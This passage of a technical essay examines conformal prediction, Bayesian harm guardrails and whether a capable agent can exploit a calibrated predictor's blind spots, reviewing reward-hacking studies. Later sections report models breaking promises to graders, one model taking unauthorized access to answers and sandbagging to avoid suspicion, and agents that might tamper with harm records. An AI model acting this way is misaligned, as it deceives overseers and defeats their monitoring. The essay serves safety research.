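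| Largest ratio β | Miscoverage level | Calibration examples needed | Width, normal errors | Width, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 999 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

These widths may be acceptable if the predictor has no very large errors, but if it is badly wrong in a small part of the library, the errors there determine the width for every input. Pournaderi notes that the actual miss rate is also typically far below α, because few shifts are as bad as the worst one.

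A cleverer method can't do much better. If the optimizer draws only from a group that makes up a share 1/β of the library, each member of the group becomes β times as likely to be drawn. A method that covers all shifts up to β must therefore cover every group of that size. For continuous inputs, Barber and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average width of any such method's prediction sets. At α = 0.1, the bound implies that these sets can be on average at most 10% narrower than the best interval that someone who already knew the distribution could build at level α/β. Even that reduction requires the method to return an empty set sometimes.

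### Choosing which shifts to cover

The engineer can get narrower intervals by covering only some groups. The simplest way is to calibrate separately within each group, which also works when the outcomes define the groups. Vovk tested this version on 4,601 spam and ordinary emails. With a target error rate of 5%, standard conformal sets missed the true class for 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of ordinary email. When Vovk calibrated the two classes separately, both rates were close to 5.1%. Vovk advises against using categories with fewer than about 100 examples.

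Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues compute a separate cutoff for each group with enough calibration examples, then give each input the largest cutoff of any group that contains it. If the cutoff is 0.6 for the whole library, 0.9 for sequences with a mutation at a certain position and 1.7 for heavily mutated sequences, a heavily mutated sequence gets 1.7 whether or not it has a mutation at that position.

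As the engineer adds groups, more inputs fall into at least one group with large errors, so the intervals widen. Even a simple family can contain too many groups. Suppose each input is described by a list of numbers, and a group is any set of inputs for which some weighted sum of these numbers exceeds a threshold. Barber and colleagues' result implies that, with 1,000 examples and at least 2,001 numbers per input, covering all these groups requires intervals as wide as covering every group of the same size.

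Another option is to choose weights instead of groups. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a condition that partly avoids the impossibility result. For a chosen function h of the input, the average of

h(X) × (1 if the set contains the outcome, 0 if not, minus 0.9)

must be zero. If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this means 90% coverage in that group. If h is a likelihood ratio, it means 90% coverage under the corresponding shift. An engineer with a fixed predictor f could choose exp(2f), exp(4f) and exp(6f). Intervals that met all three conditions would have 90% coverage for optimizers with λ = 2, 4 or 6, and for any random mixture of the three. Requiring the condition for every possible h would bring back the impossible guarantee.

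All these methods protect only against the shifts on the engineer's list. An optimizer may pick inputs from a group on that list but concentrate them in a small part of the group that she didn't list separately.

### Taking the most pessimistic credible theory

The impossibility result applies to methods that make no assumptions about how outcomes depend on inputs. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, notes that coverage at individual inputs is possible if one postulates a probability distribution, as Bayesians do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take this approach for AI agents in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They want a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm for each action an agent proposes and rejects those whose estimate is too high.

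Their method starts with a finite or countably infinite list of theories. Each theory gives a probability for every possible sequence of observations and a probability of harm for every action in every situation. Each also has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior weight as observations arrive. They assume that one theory on the list is true, but nobody knows which.

Averaging the harm probabilities over the posterior could hide a high probability of harm under a less likely theory. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest harm probability among the theories that are still credible. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. (They write c as α, but it is unrelated to miscoverage.) The table shows an example with four theories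 and one action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of the total so far | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.29 | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.11 | 30% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.05 | 80% |

At c = 0.2, only the first two theories are credible, and the estimate is 2%. It rises to 30% at c = 0.1 and to 80% at c = 0.04. The posterior average is 8.1%, so when the cut-off is high, a guardrail that takes the maximum is less cautious than one that takes the average.

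Let π be the prior weight of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if c < δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true harm probability ≤ highest harm probability among the credible theories

at all times and for all actions and situations. The observations need not be independent. Each may depend on everything that came before, including the agent's own earlier choices.

### The proof, and why searching doesn't break the bound

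The proof follows the posterior weight of the true theory. Let W be 1 divided by that weight. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight by p(z)/m(z), where p(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and m(z) is the average probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. W is therefore multiplied by m(z)/p(z). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected new value of W is

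Σ p(z) × W × m(z)/p(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W.

So W never increases in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale, like a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game. By Ville's inequality (1939), such a gambler has at most a 1/k chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by k. With k = 1/δ, the true theory's weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior weight.

If the weight never falls that low, it stays above c, because c < δπ. The total in the credibility test can't exceed 1, so the true theory always passes. The highest harm probability among the credible theories is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

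If the true theory is in the credible set, the bound holds for all actions at once. An agent can therefore search a million actions and propose the one with the highest reward among those the guardrail accepts, and the probability that the bound fails is still at most δ. By contrast, choosing among N conformal intervals can multiply the miss rate by up to N.

The risk δ also differs in kind from a miss rate. Conformal intervals tend to spread their misses over many inputs and many repetitions. But if the early observations are misleading, the true theory can drop out of the credible set and stay out, and the guardrail may then be wrong about the same dangerous actions indefinitely. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only δ, a rival theory predicts it with certainty, and both make the same predictions from then on. If δ is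 5% and the true theory's prior weight is 1%, its weight falls to about 0.05% after that observation and never recovers.

### What the prior has to do

The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior weight. Without that, the posterior may never settle. For example, a coin may be fair when the only two theories considered give heads a 60% chance and a 40% chance. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails will grow arbitrarily large in both directions, so the posterior will forever switch between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If only one theory predicts harm, the guardrail will repeatedly give that prediction almost no weight.

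A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also gives each theory less prior weight. If the true theory's weight is one in a million and δ is 5%, c must be below 0.00000005. If a guardrail includes so many unlikely theories, then for almost any action, at least one of them may predict harm.

The problem behind the impossibility result also makes the guardrail too cautious. Suppose a simple theory with a prior weight of 50% predicts that 1,000 untested actions are harmless. For each action, an alternative theory with a prior weight of 0.05% makes the same predictions except that this action is harmful. Data on other actions can't distinguish these theories, just as measurements elsewhere could not reveal an anomaly in a tiny region. For the guarantee to hold at δ = 5% when one of the alternative theories is true, c must be below 0.000025. All 1,000 alternatives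 then remain credible, so the guardrail rejects all 1,000 actions. At c = 0.01 it accepts them all, although the prior gives a 50% chance that one is harmful.

The Bayesian bound is therefore useful only if the prior rules out most such exceptions or makes them very unlikely. Nothing in the data shows that this assumption is correct. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

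The second condition is exact calculation, because the theorem uses true posteriors. These are impossible to compute for most realistic sets of theories. A neural network could be trained to approximate them, but finding the credible set is much harder. The guardrail also has to search for the most pessimistic credible theory each time the agent proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for approximation errors, including loopholes that an agent might learn to find.

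### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a problem small enough to satisfy both conditions. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has ten features that are either 0 or 1, and its average reward is the number of features set to 1 that are also on a hidden list. The theories are the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and all start with equal weight. The agent sees each reward with random noise and prefers arms with high expected rewards.

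If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most likely to cause an explosion, so safety conflicts with reward. An episode also ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and for several levels of acceptable harm per action.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
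|---|---|---|
| True harm probability | Almost none at strict levels, many when a 10% risk per action is allowed | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at strict levels, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Credible theories, c close to 0 | Few | Low, since it rejects nearly every arm |
| Credible theories, middling c | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes more | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes less |
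| Credible theories, c close to 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions reduce it |

Limiting the risk of an explosion to 10% per action does not limit it to 10% per episode. Even with perfect knowledge, this limit leads to many explosions. If every action carried a 10% risk, 93% of episodes would end in an explosion.

No value of the cut-off c was both safe and rewarding at every level of acceptable harm, and the theorem helps little in choosing one. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 10% requires c to be below about 0.0001. There is no guarantee if c is above 1/1,024.

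The researchers also checked the harm estimates, using an agent that chose arms at random, with no explosions or rejections. At large values of c, the estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a high cut-off usually gave an estimate that was too low. The bound held often overall because of the less dangerous arms, so an evaluator who checked only how often it held would miss this problem.

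The posterior average performed well because the researchers drew the hidden list from the agent's own prior, which is when shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse. This estimate is correct on average over hidden lists, whereas the bound from the credible theories, with a low enough c, holds with high probability for each list.

### Deferring to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops the idea of using a mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very bad reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, an unfamiliar plan can improve the agent's rewards only slightly, while under its prior the plan might lead to −L.

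With L = 99, for example, a plan that yields 1 forever with probability 1 − p, and −99 forever with probability p, has an expected value of 1 − 100p. An agent that already expects 0.9 will reject this plan if p is greater than 0.1%. If even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor (a person or a trusted AI policy) takes over. Mentors also take control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them. This probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

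Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that if a sufficiently short computer program can recognise a type of event, the agent will not cause such an event on its own before one has happened under a mentor. So if the mentors are safe, the agent is safe with respect to these simple events. This replaces some of the caution about untested actions with trust in the mentors, but the agent's prior must still give positive weight to the true environment. The theory uses an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly.

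### Guarantees for an approximate posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate the posterior probability that statements about the world are true, and using it as a guardrail that withholds outputs whose predicted risk is too high. They assume that, as training continues, its estimates approach the exact posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries it receives, so it rarely gives a confident estimate where the exact posterior is uncertain.

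This is again an average over inputs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. Suppose it is overconfident on one query in 10,000. By the βα argument, an agent whose proposals made such queries up to 1,000 times more likely could raise their share of all queries to as much as 10%. The assumption about training covers the queries that arise in deployment, so it would have to hold for the queries this agent produces.

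The paper's safety theorem concerns a different risk, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. It does not cover harm from isolated accidental errors, and it measures safety against the exact posterior, not the true state of the world. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a predictor that matches the posterior exactly may let a harmful action through.

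## Could a capable agent steer toward poorly calibrated regions?

A guardrail of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose still lets an agent choose among the actions that pass, and these may include harmful ones whose risk the predictor underestimates. If the agent tends to choose those actions, even a well-calibrated guardrail may give little protection.

### Ten thousand actions with the same estimate

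Suppose a predictor gives each of 10,000 actions a 1% chance of harm, when 100 of them are certain to cause harm and the other 9,900 are harmless. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the actions it rates at 1% are harmful. An auditor who tried 500 actions at random would see about five cases of harm, as predicted. A guardrail that rejects anything above 2% accepts all 10,000. But if the 100 harmful actions have the highest reward, an agent that maximizes reward will choose one of them and cause harm every time.

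A second predictor that gave those 100 actions a probability of 100% and the rest 0% would be calibrated too. The first predictor has no feature that separates the harmful actions from the others, so 1% is the best it can do. The agent may have more information than the first predictor, and even a weak link between reward and harm matters. Suppose the reward is high for 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Then 575 actions have a high reward, and 80 of them, or 14%, are harmful.

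As we saw earlier, a correct posterior needs no correction for selection, provided the selection depends only on data the posterior already includes. Here the agent's choice depends on something else, so the choice is evidence about harm. A guardrail could account for this by assigning a 10% probability to the agent always picking a harmful action, and otherwise treating the choice as random. Its estimated probability of harm for any proposal would then be 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9%. It would reject every proposal, because it still couldn't distinguish the harmful actions from the harmless ones.

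### The four premises

The general argument that a capable agent will defeat a calibrated predictor has four premises:

1. The predictor makes errors on some actions within the agent's reach.
2. These errors tend to fall on actions with high ratings or high reward.
3. The agent searches hard enough to find them.
4. Nothing reveals the error before the agent acts.

Almost any learned predictor makes errors on some inputs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models of environments, notes that a model's confidence may not match its actual errors, especially where data are sparse. When an agent plans several steps ahead, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors can carry a plan far from the training data. In a narrow task, though, the agent may be unable to reach the inputs where the predictor is wrong. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small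 differences between predicted and actual returns for a planner that swings up a simulated two-link pendulum, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. This was probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. An agent with longer plans and many possible actions has more opportunities to reach inputs where the predictor is wrong.

The second premise holds automatically when an agent maximizes the predictor's own rating, because of the optimizer's curse. It is less certain when the predictor estimates harm and the agent pursues something else. If reward were unrelated to harm in the 10,000-action example, the harm rate would stay at 1% however hard the agent searched. If harmful actions had lower rewards, the rate would be lower. The premise is most plausible where precautions take time or money, since skipping them raises both reward and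 risk.

Most of the evidence on the third premise comes from reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. If one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest predicted ratings, picking the top-rated answer from a large enough pool will almost certainly yield a bad one, as with the top-rated misses in the previous section.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether more capable agents exploit errors more. In one study, more capable agents often achieved higher measured reward and lower true reward than weaker ones. In another, the size of the language model made little difference, and larger reward models gave better results. A stronger agent may therefore do no more damage than a weaker one if its predictor improves too.

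As for the fourth premise, disagreement between several predictors could serve as a warning, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that it can't reveal an error that all the predictors share. If every judge on a panel gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all the judges overrated it. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two.

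Outside measurements of quality can bound how much search can lower the quality of the chosen answer, but this may take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derive such a bound using two outside measurements with independent errors. Their test on real answers had 80 pairs and gave a bound too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Blind search

An agent can exploit a predictor's errors without a model of the predictor, just by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest rating. This can backfire. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which true reward rose and then fell as a policy moved away from its starting point.

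In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. They also tested a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to school maths problems. The network's error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward model's rating. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct.

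| Questions | Reward model, best result | Reward model, 512 answers | With penalty, best result | With penalty, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Harder maths | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The best result is the highest accuracy at any number of answers. Without the penalty, accuracy fell on all three sets of questions as the search went on, and on mixed reasoning it fell almost to zero. The penalty prevented most of the loss on school maths but much less of it on mixed reasoning, which was unlike the data used to train the penalty. On those questions, using the reward model's ratings gave worse results than ignoring them and choosing the most familiar of 512 answers, which gave 22.1% accuracy.

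In a separate comparison on school maths, raising the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy with 512 answers from 72.5% to 81.0%.

If a penalty misses some errors, a larger search can still find them. Suppose again that one answer in 1,000 is bad but top-rated, and that a penalty catches 95% of these, leaving one in 20,000. The chance of choosing a bad answer from 512 falls from 40% to 2.5%, but with 100,000 answers it is over 99%. The penalty lets the agent search twenty times as many answers at the same risk.

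Averaging several predictors has a similar limit. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 0.625σ², and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges. They also show that, under suitable assumptions about the errors, when a panel picks the best of K answers, its score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias, where v is the variance of the panel's average error. This bound grows slowly with K, rising by 63% when K goes from 32 to 10,000.

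The bound also holds for a search that adapts to earlier ratings, but only if the errors remain unbiased and no more variable given the search's full history. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a policy keeps training against the judges.

### Training against the predictor

Training changes an agent's parameters so that behavior the predictor rated highly becomes more likely, which means the agent doesn't have to find the same predictor error again by chance. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained on such scores can learn to apologize even when there is no reason to.

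In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find errors in a target reward model by producing answers that the target rated highly and a second reward model rated poorly. In a simulation, a larger reward model's scores stood in for true quality. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target rated an answer above average while the answer's true quality was about two standard deviations below average.

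On test questions, ordinary training against the target succeeded in this sense 1.3% of the time, even when it ran for three times the length that gave the best true quality. The directed search succeeded on every question, though it had four attempts at each. According to human or AI judges, it also succeeded in more than 80% of cases against three leading reward models of the time, the largest with 340 billion parameters. So a fairly small model could find the errors, but ordinary training found few of the worst ones.

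A common defence is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty during training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by assuming that an adversary picks the distribution of the true reward, at a cost of β times its divergence from the predictor's stated distribution. The adjusted reward is the lowest possible sum of the average reward and this cost. If the stated distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adjusted reward is

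μ − σ²/(2β).

A large β gives the ordinary mean. As β shrinks, the rule becomes more pessimistic.

Suppose β = 1. Answer A has a predicted reward of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and answer B has 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The adjusted rewards are 2.98 and 2.48, so the agent prefers A. But if several reward models make the same mistake about B, and the standard deviation of their ratings is only 0.2, B's adjusted reward is 3.58 and the agent prefers it. Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if the stated uncertainty tracks the real uncertainty. Estimates from a few models are also imprecise. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

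Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on answers from their directed search (−0.70). Disagreement may therefore help detect extreme cases but be of little use otherwise. Even the stronger correlation may overstate how useful disagreement is, because the search targeted answers on which the two models disagreed, not answers that both overrated.

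Uncertainty penalties have worked in several other experiments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward exploitation in simple grid worlds. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained a walking robot's policy inside a learned model of its environment. Without a penalty, the policy achieved higher predicted reward but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced the gap between the learned model and a conventional simulation but also lowered predicted reward.

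Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that training a model more cautiously can lead it to exploit reward models more later. They trained a language model at three levels of caution, measured by how strongly training kept it near its starting point, then trained it further against a group of reward models. Their measure of exploitation rose with the level of caution, from 31 to 43 to 146. This is weak evidence, because three unrelated numbers would fall in that order one time in six. Predicted reward was also lower than true reward for most of the training, whereas exploitation would make it higher.

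### An agent that models its evaluator

An agent steers deliberately if it represents how the evaluator works and uses that representation to choose its actions. This is hard to detect because an agent that aims for high scores and one that aims to do the task well behave identically whenever the evaluator rewards good work.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Its test of honesty works as follows.

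1. Write two sets of synthetic documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies a programming task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs that tool to finish.
4. Compare how often the two copies break the promise.

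They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise at a similarly high rate before it had seen any documents, so most of the increase came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

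Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the late version followed the grader more strongly than the early one, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Its response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The researchers considered whether later versions might absorb the documents better, but concluded that this did not adequately explain the results.

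Models that other researchers had trained to exploit graders also responded more strongly. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in nearly all comparisons. The exceptions came from a model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests.

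Other evidence bears more directly on whether agents can recognize an evaluator's weak points. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit. They also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. The model was trying to suppress the warning that is missing under the fourth premise.

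None of these experiments tested whether an agent given a predictor with stated uncertainty would seek out regions where that uncertainty was too low. They show that some models represent their evaluator and act on what it rewards. An agent that deliberately steered past a calibrated guardrail would combine this behavior with the kind of search that Bukharin and colleagues had to set up by hand.

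### Conformal assumptions under strain

Conformal corrections don't require an accurate predictor, but they rely on other assumptions that a capable agent can make less likely to hold.

The first is a known distribution of actions. *Conformal Policy Control* relies on an agent knowing how likely each policy is to take an action, even if it doesn't know how the world will respond. In the 10,000-action example, this is enough to estimate the harm rate. The likelihood ratio is 100 for harmful actions and 0 for the others. If the operator has records of 1,000 random actions, about ten will have a positive weight. All of those caused harm, so the weighted estimate of the harm rate is close to 100%.

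But this works only if the records identify individual actions. If they contain only the features that the predictor uses, all 10,000 actions look the same. The ratio is then 1 for every action, and the estimate remains 1%.

Long plans make the ratios harder to control. If each of 100 steps is 5% more likely under the new policy than under the old one, the whole plan is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely. By the earlier rule of thumb, a finite 90% interval would require records of nearly 1,200 comparable plans. An agent capable enough to invent a new kind of plan may have no comparable records, and then reweighting past data cannot help.

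The link from action to outcome must also stay the same. With the coarse records, it appears to change, because the same recorded action leads to harm 1% of the time when the choice is random and every time when the agent chooses. An agent can also change the link itself, for example by disabling a safety device or persuading people to respond differently, much as a published forecast can change what it predicts.

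Finally, the labels have to be accurate, because conformal methods limit only the rate of recorded harm. Suppose an agent's actions cause harm 8% of the time but half of these cases go unrecorded. The recorded harm rate is then 4%. An operator who tolerates 5% would conclude that the policy is safe and might allow it to take more risks.

### When the record of harm is wrong

Bengio and colleagues analyse this problem for their Bayesian guardrail. They describe an environment whose state has two parts, one that determines whether harm has occurred and one that covers everything else. Harm is recorded reliably except in a few situations that are difficult to reach. An agent that can reach one of these situations can cause harm without leaving a record.

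Two theories can agree about everything except what the record means. In the first, the record shows when harm has occurred, and in the second, it shows when someone or something has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories give the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights, however many correct labels are added.

If the recording fails, the evidence favors the wrong theory. Suppose the two theories start with equal weight and an action causes harm that goes unrecorded. If the first theory gave this blank record a probability of 1% and the second gave it 100%, the first theory's weight relative to the second falls to one hundredth, and after another such failure to one ten-thousandth. The guardrail then relies on the second theory, which predicts records and ignores unrecorded harm.

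The paper's remedy is to act before the first failure. If the credibility cut-off is low enough, both theories very probably stay in the credible set for as long as the recording works. If the first theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can reject an action that it expects to cause tampering. But a low cut-off also keeps many other pessimistic theories in the set, which leads to the excessive caution described in the previous section. Once tampering has succeeded, the theory that counts it as harm may no longer be credible.

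An agent might also get past the guardrail without altering the record. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in an approximate risk estimator. Neural networks, the likely choice for such an estimator, are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. The closest evidence, the attacks on reward models, suggests that such loopholes exist and that training can find them. However, reward models predict people's preferences, and an estimator built to be cautious about harm might be harder to mislead.

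### Replies and their limits

One reply is to give the predictor no goals. Yoshua Bengio and others propose this in Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue outcomes in the world. It could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent. A predictor without goals has no reason to help the agent by deliberately understating risks, and Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety theorem addresses the coordinated errors that would make such help possible. But the agent still has goals, and in the 10,000-action example it causes harm every time even though the predictor is completely honest.

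A guardrail could also refuse any action whose prediction interval is infinite or, for a yes-or-no outcome, whose prediction set contains both answers. This blocks actions with too little relevant past data, including many good ones that are new. Yu and colleagues similarly object that a method for keeping the chosen answers close to a model's usual ones rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. The guardrail also needs the correct likelihood ratio. With 500 past actions and a ratio of 100, it would refuse the harmful actions at a 90% level, because that ratio requires about 900 past actions. With the coarse records, the ratio appears to be 1, and the guardrail would allow the harmful actions.

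The protection from capping the likelihood ratio depends much less on how capable the agent is. If no action may be more than five times as likely as under random choice, the 100 harmful actions together get a probability of at most 5%. This holds even if the agent has a perfect model of the predictor, because the βα bound doesn't depend on the accuracy of any estimate. The operator has to enforce the cap on the actions themselves, and for long plans on the whole plan, since small changes in likelihood at each step multiply. The cap also restricts rare actions that are very good, and a 5% risk per action adds up quickly over repeated choices, as in the exploding bandit.

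The remaining response is to measure the outcomes of the actions the agent chooses. In the 10,000-action example, this would reveal the problem within the first two choices. If the 1% estimate applied to the agent's choices, the first would have only a 1% chance of causing harm, and the chance that the first two both did would be one in 10,000. An audit of randomly chosen actions would never reveal the problem.

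Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a version of this with small language models. In each of four rounds, they collected new preference labels on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and then optimized a policy against it. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and most results are averages over eight runs. After one round, the true reward collapsed once the policy moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance when each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between predicted and true reward narrowed but did not close, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

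Keeping all the old labels worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting was also the most reliable option, because policies that had already exploited the reward model were hard to repair. Bukharin and colleagues likewise added about 1,000 of the errors they found to the reward model's training data in each round. After two rounds, their attack stopped working, though a different search might still succeed. Ordinary training could also continue three times as long before it began to exploit the reward model.

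Fresh labels arrive only after the agent has acted, so they can't prevent a first irreversible harm unless the operator can test actions in a simulation or have experts review them beforehand. They are also representative only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. The late version of o3 broke its promise 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and 87% of the time when it had learned the opposite. An estimate based on labels collected under the first condition would have been far too low for the second.
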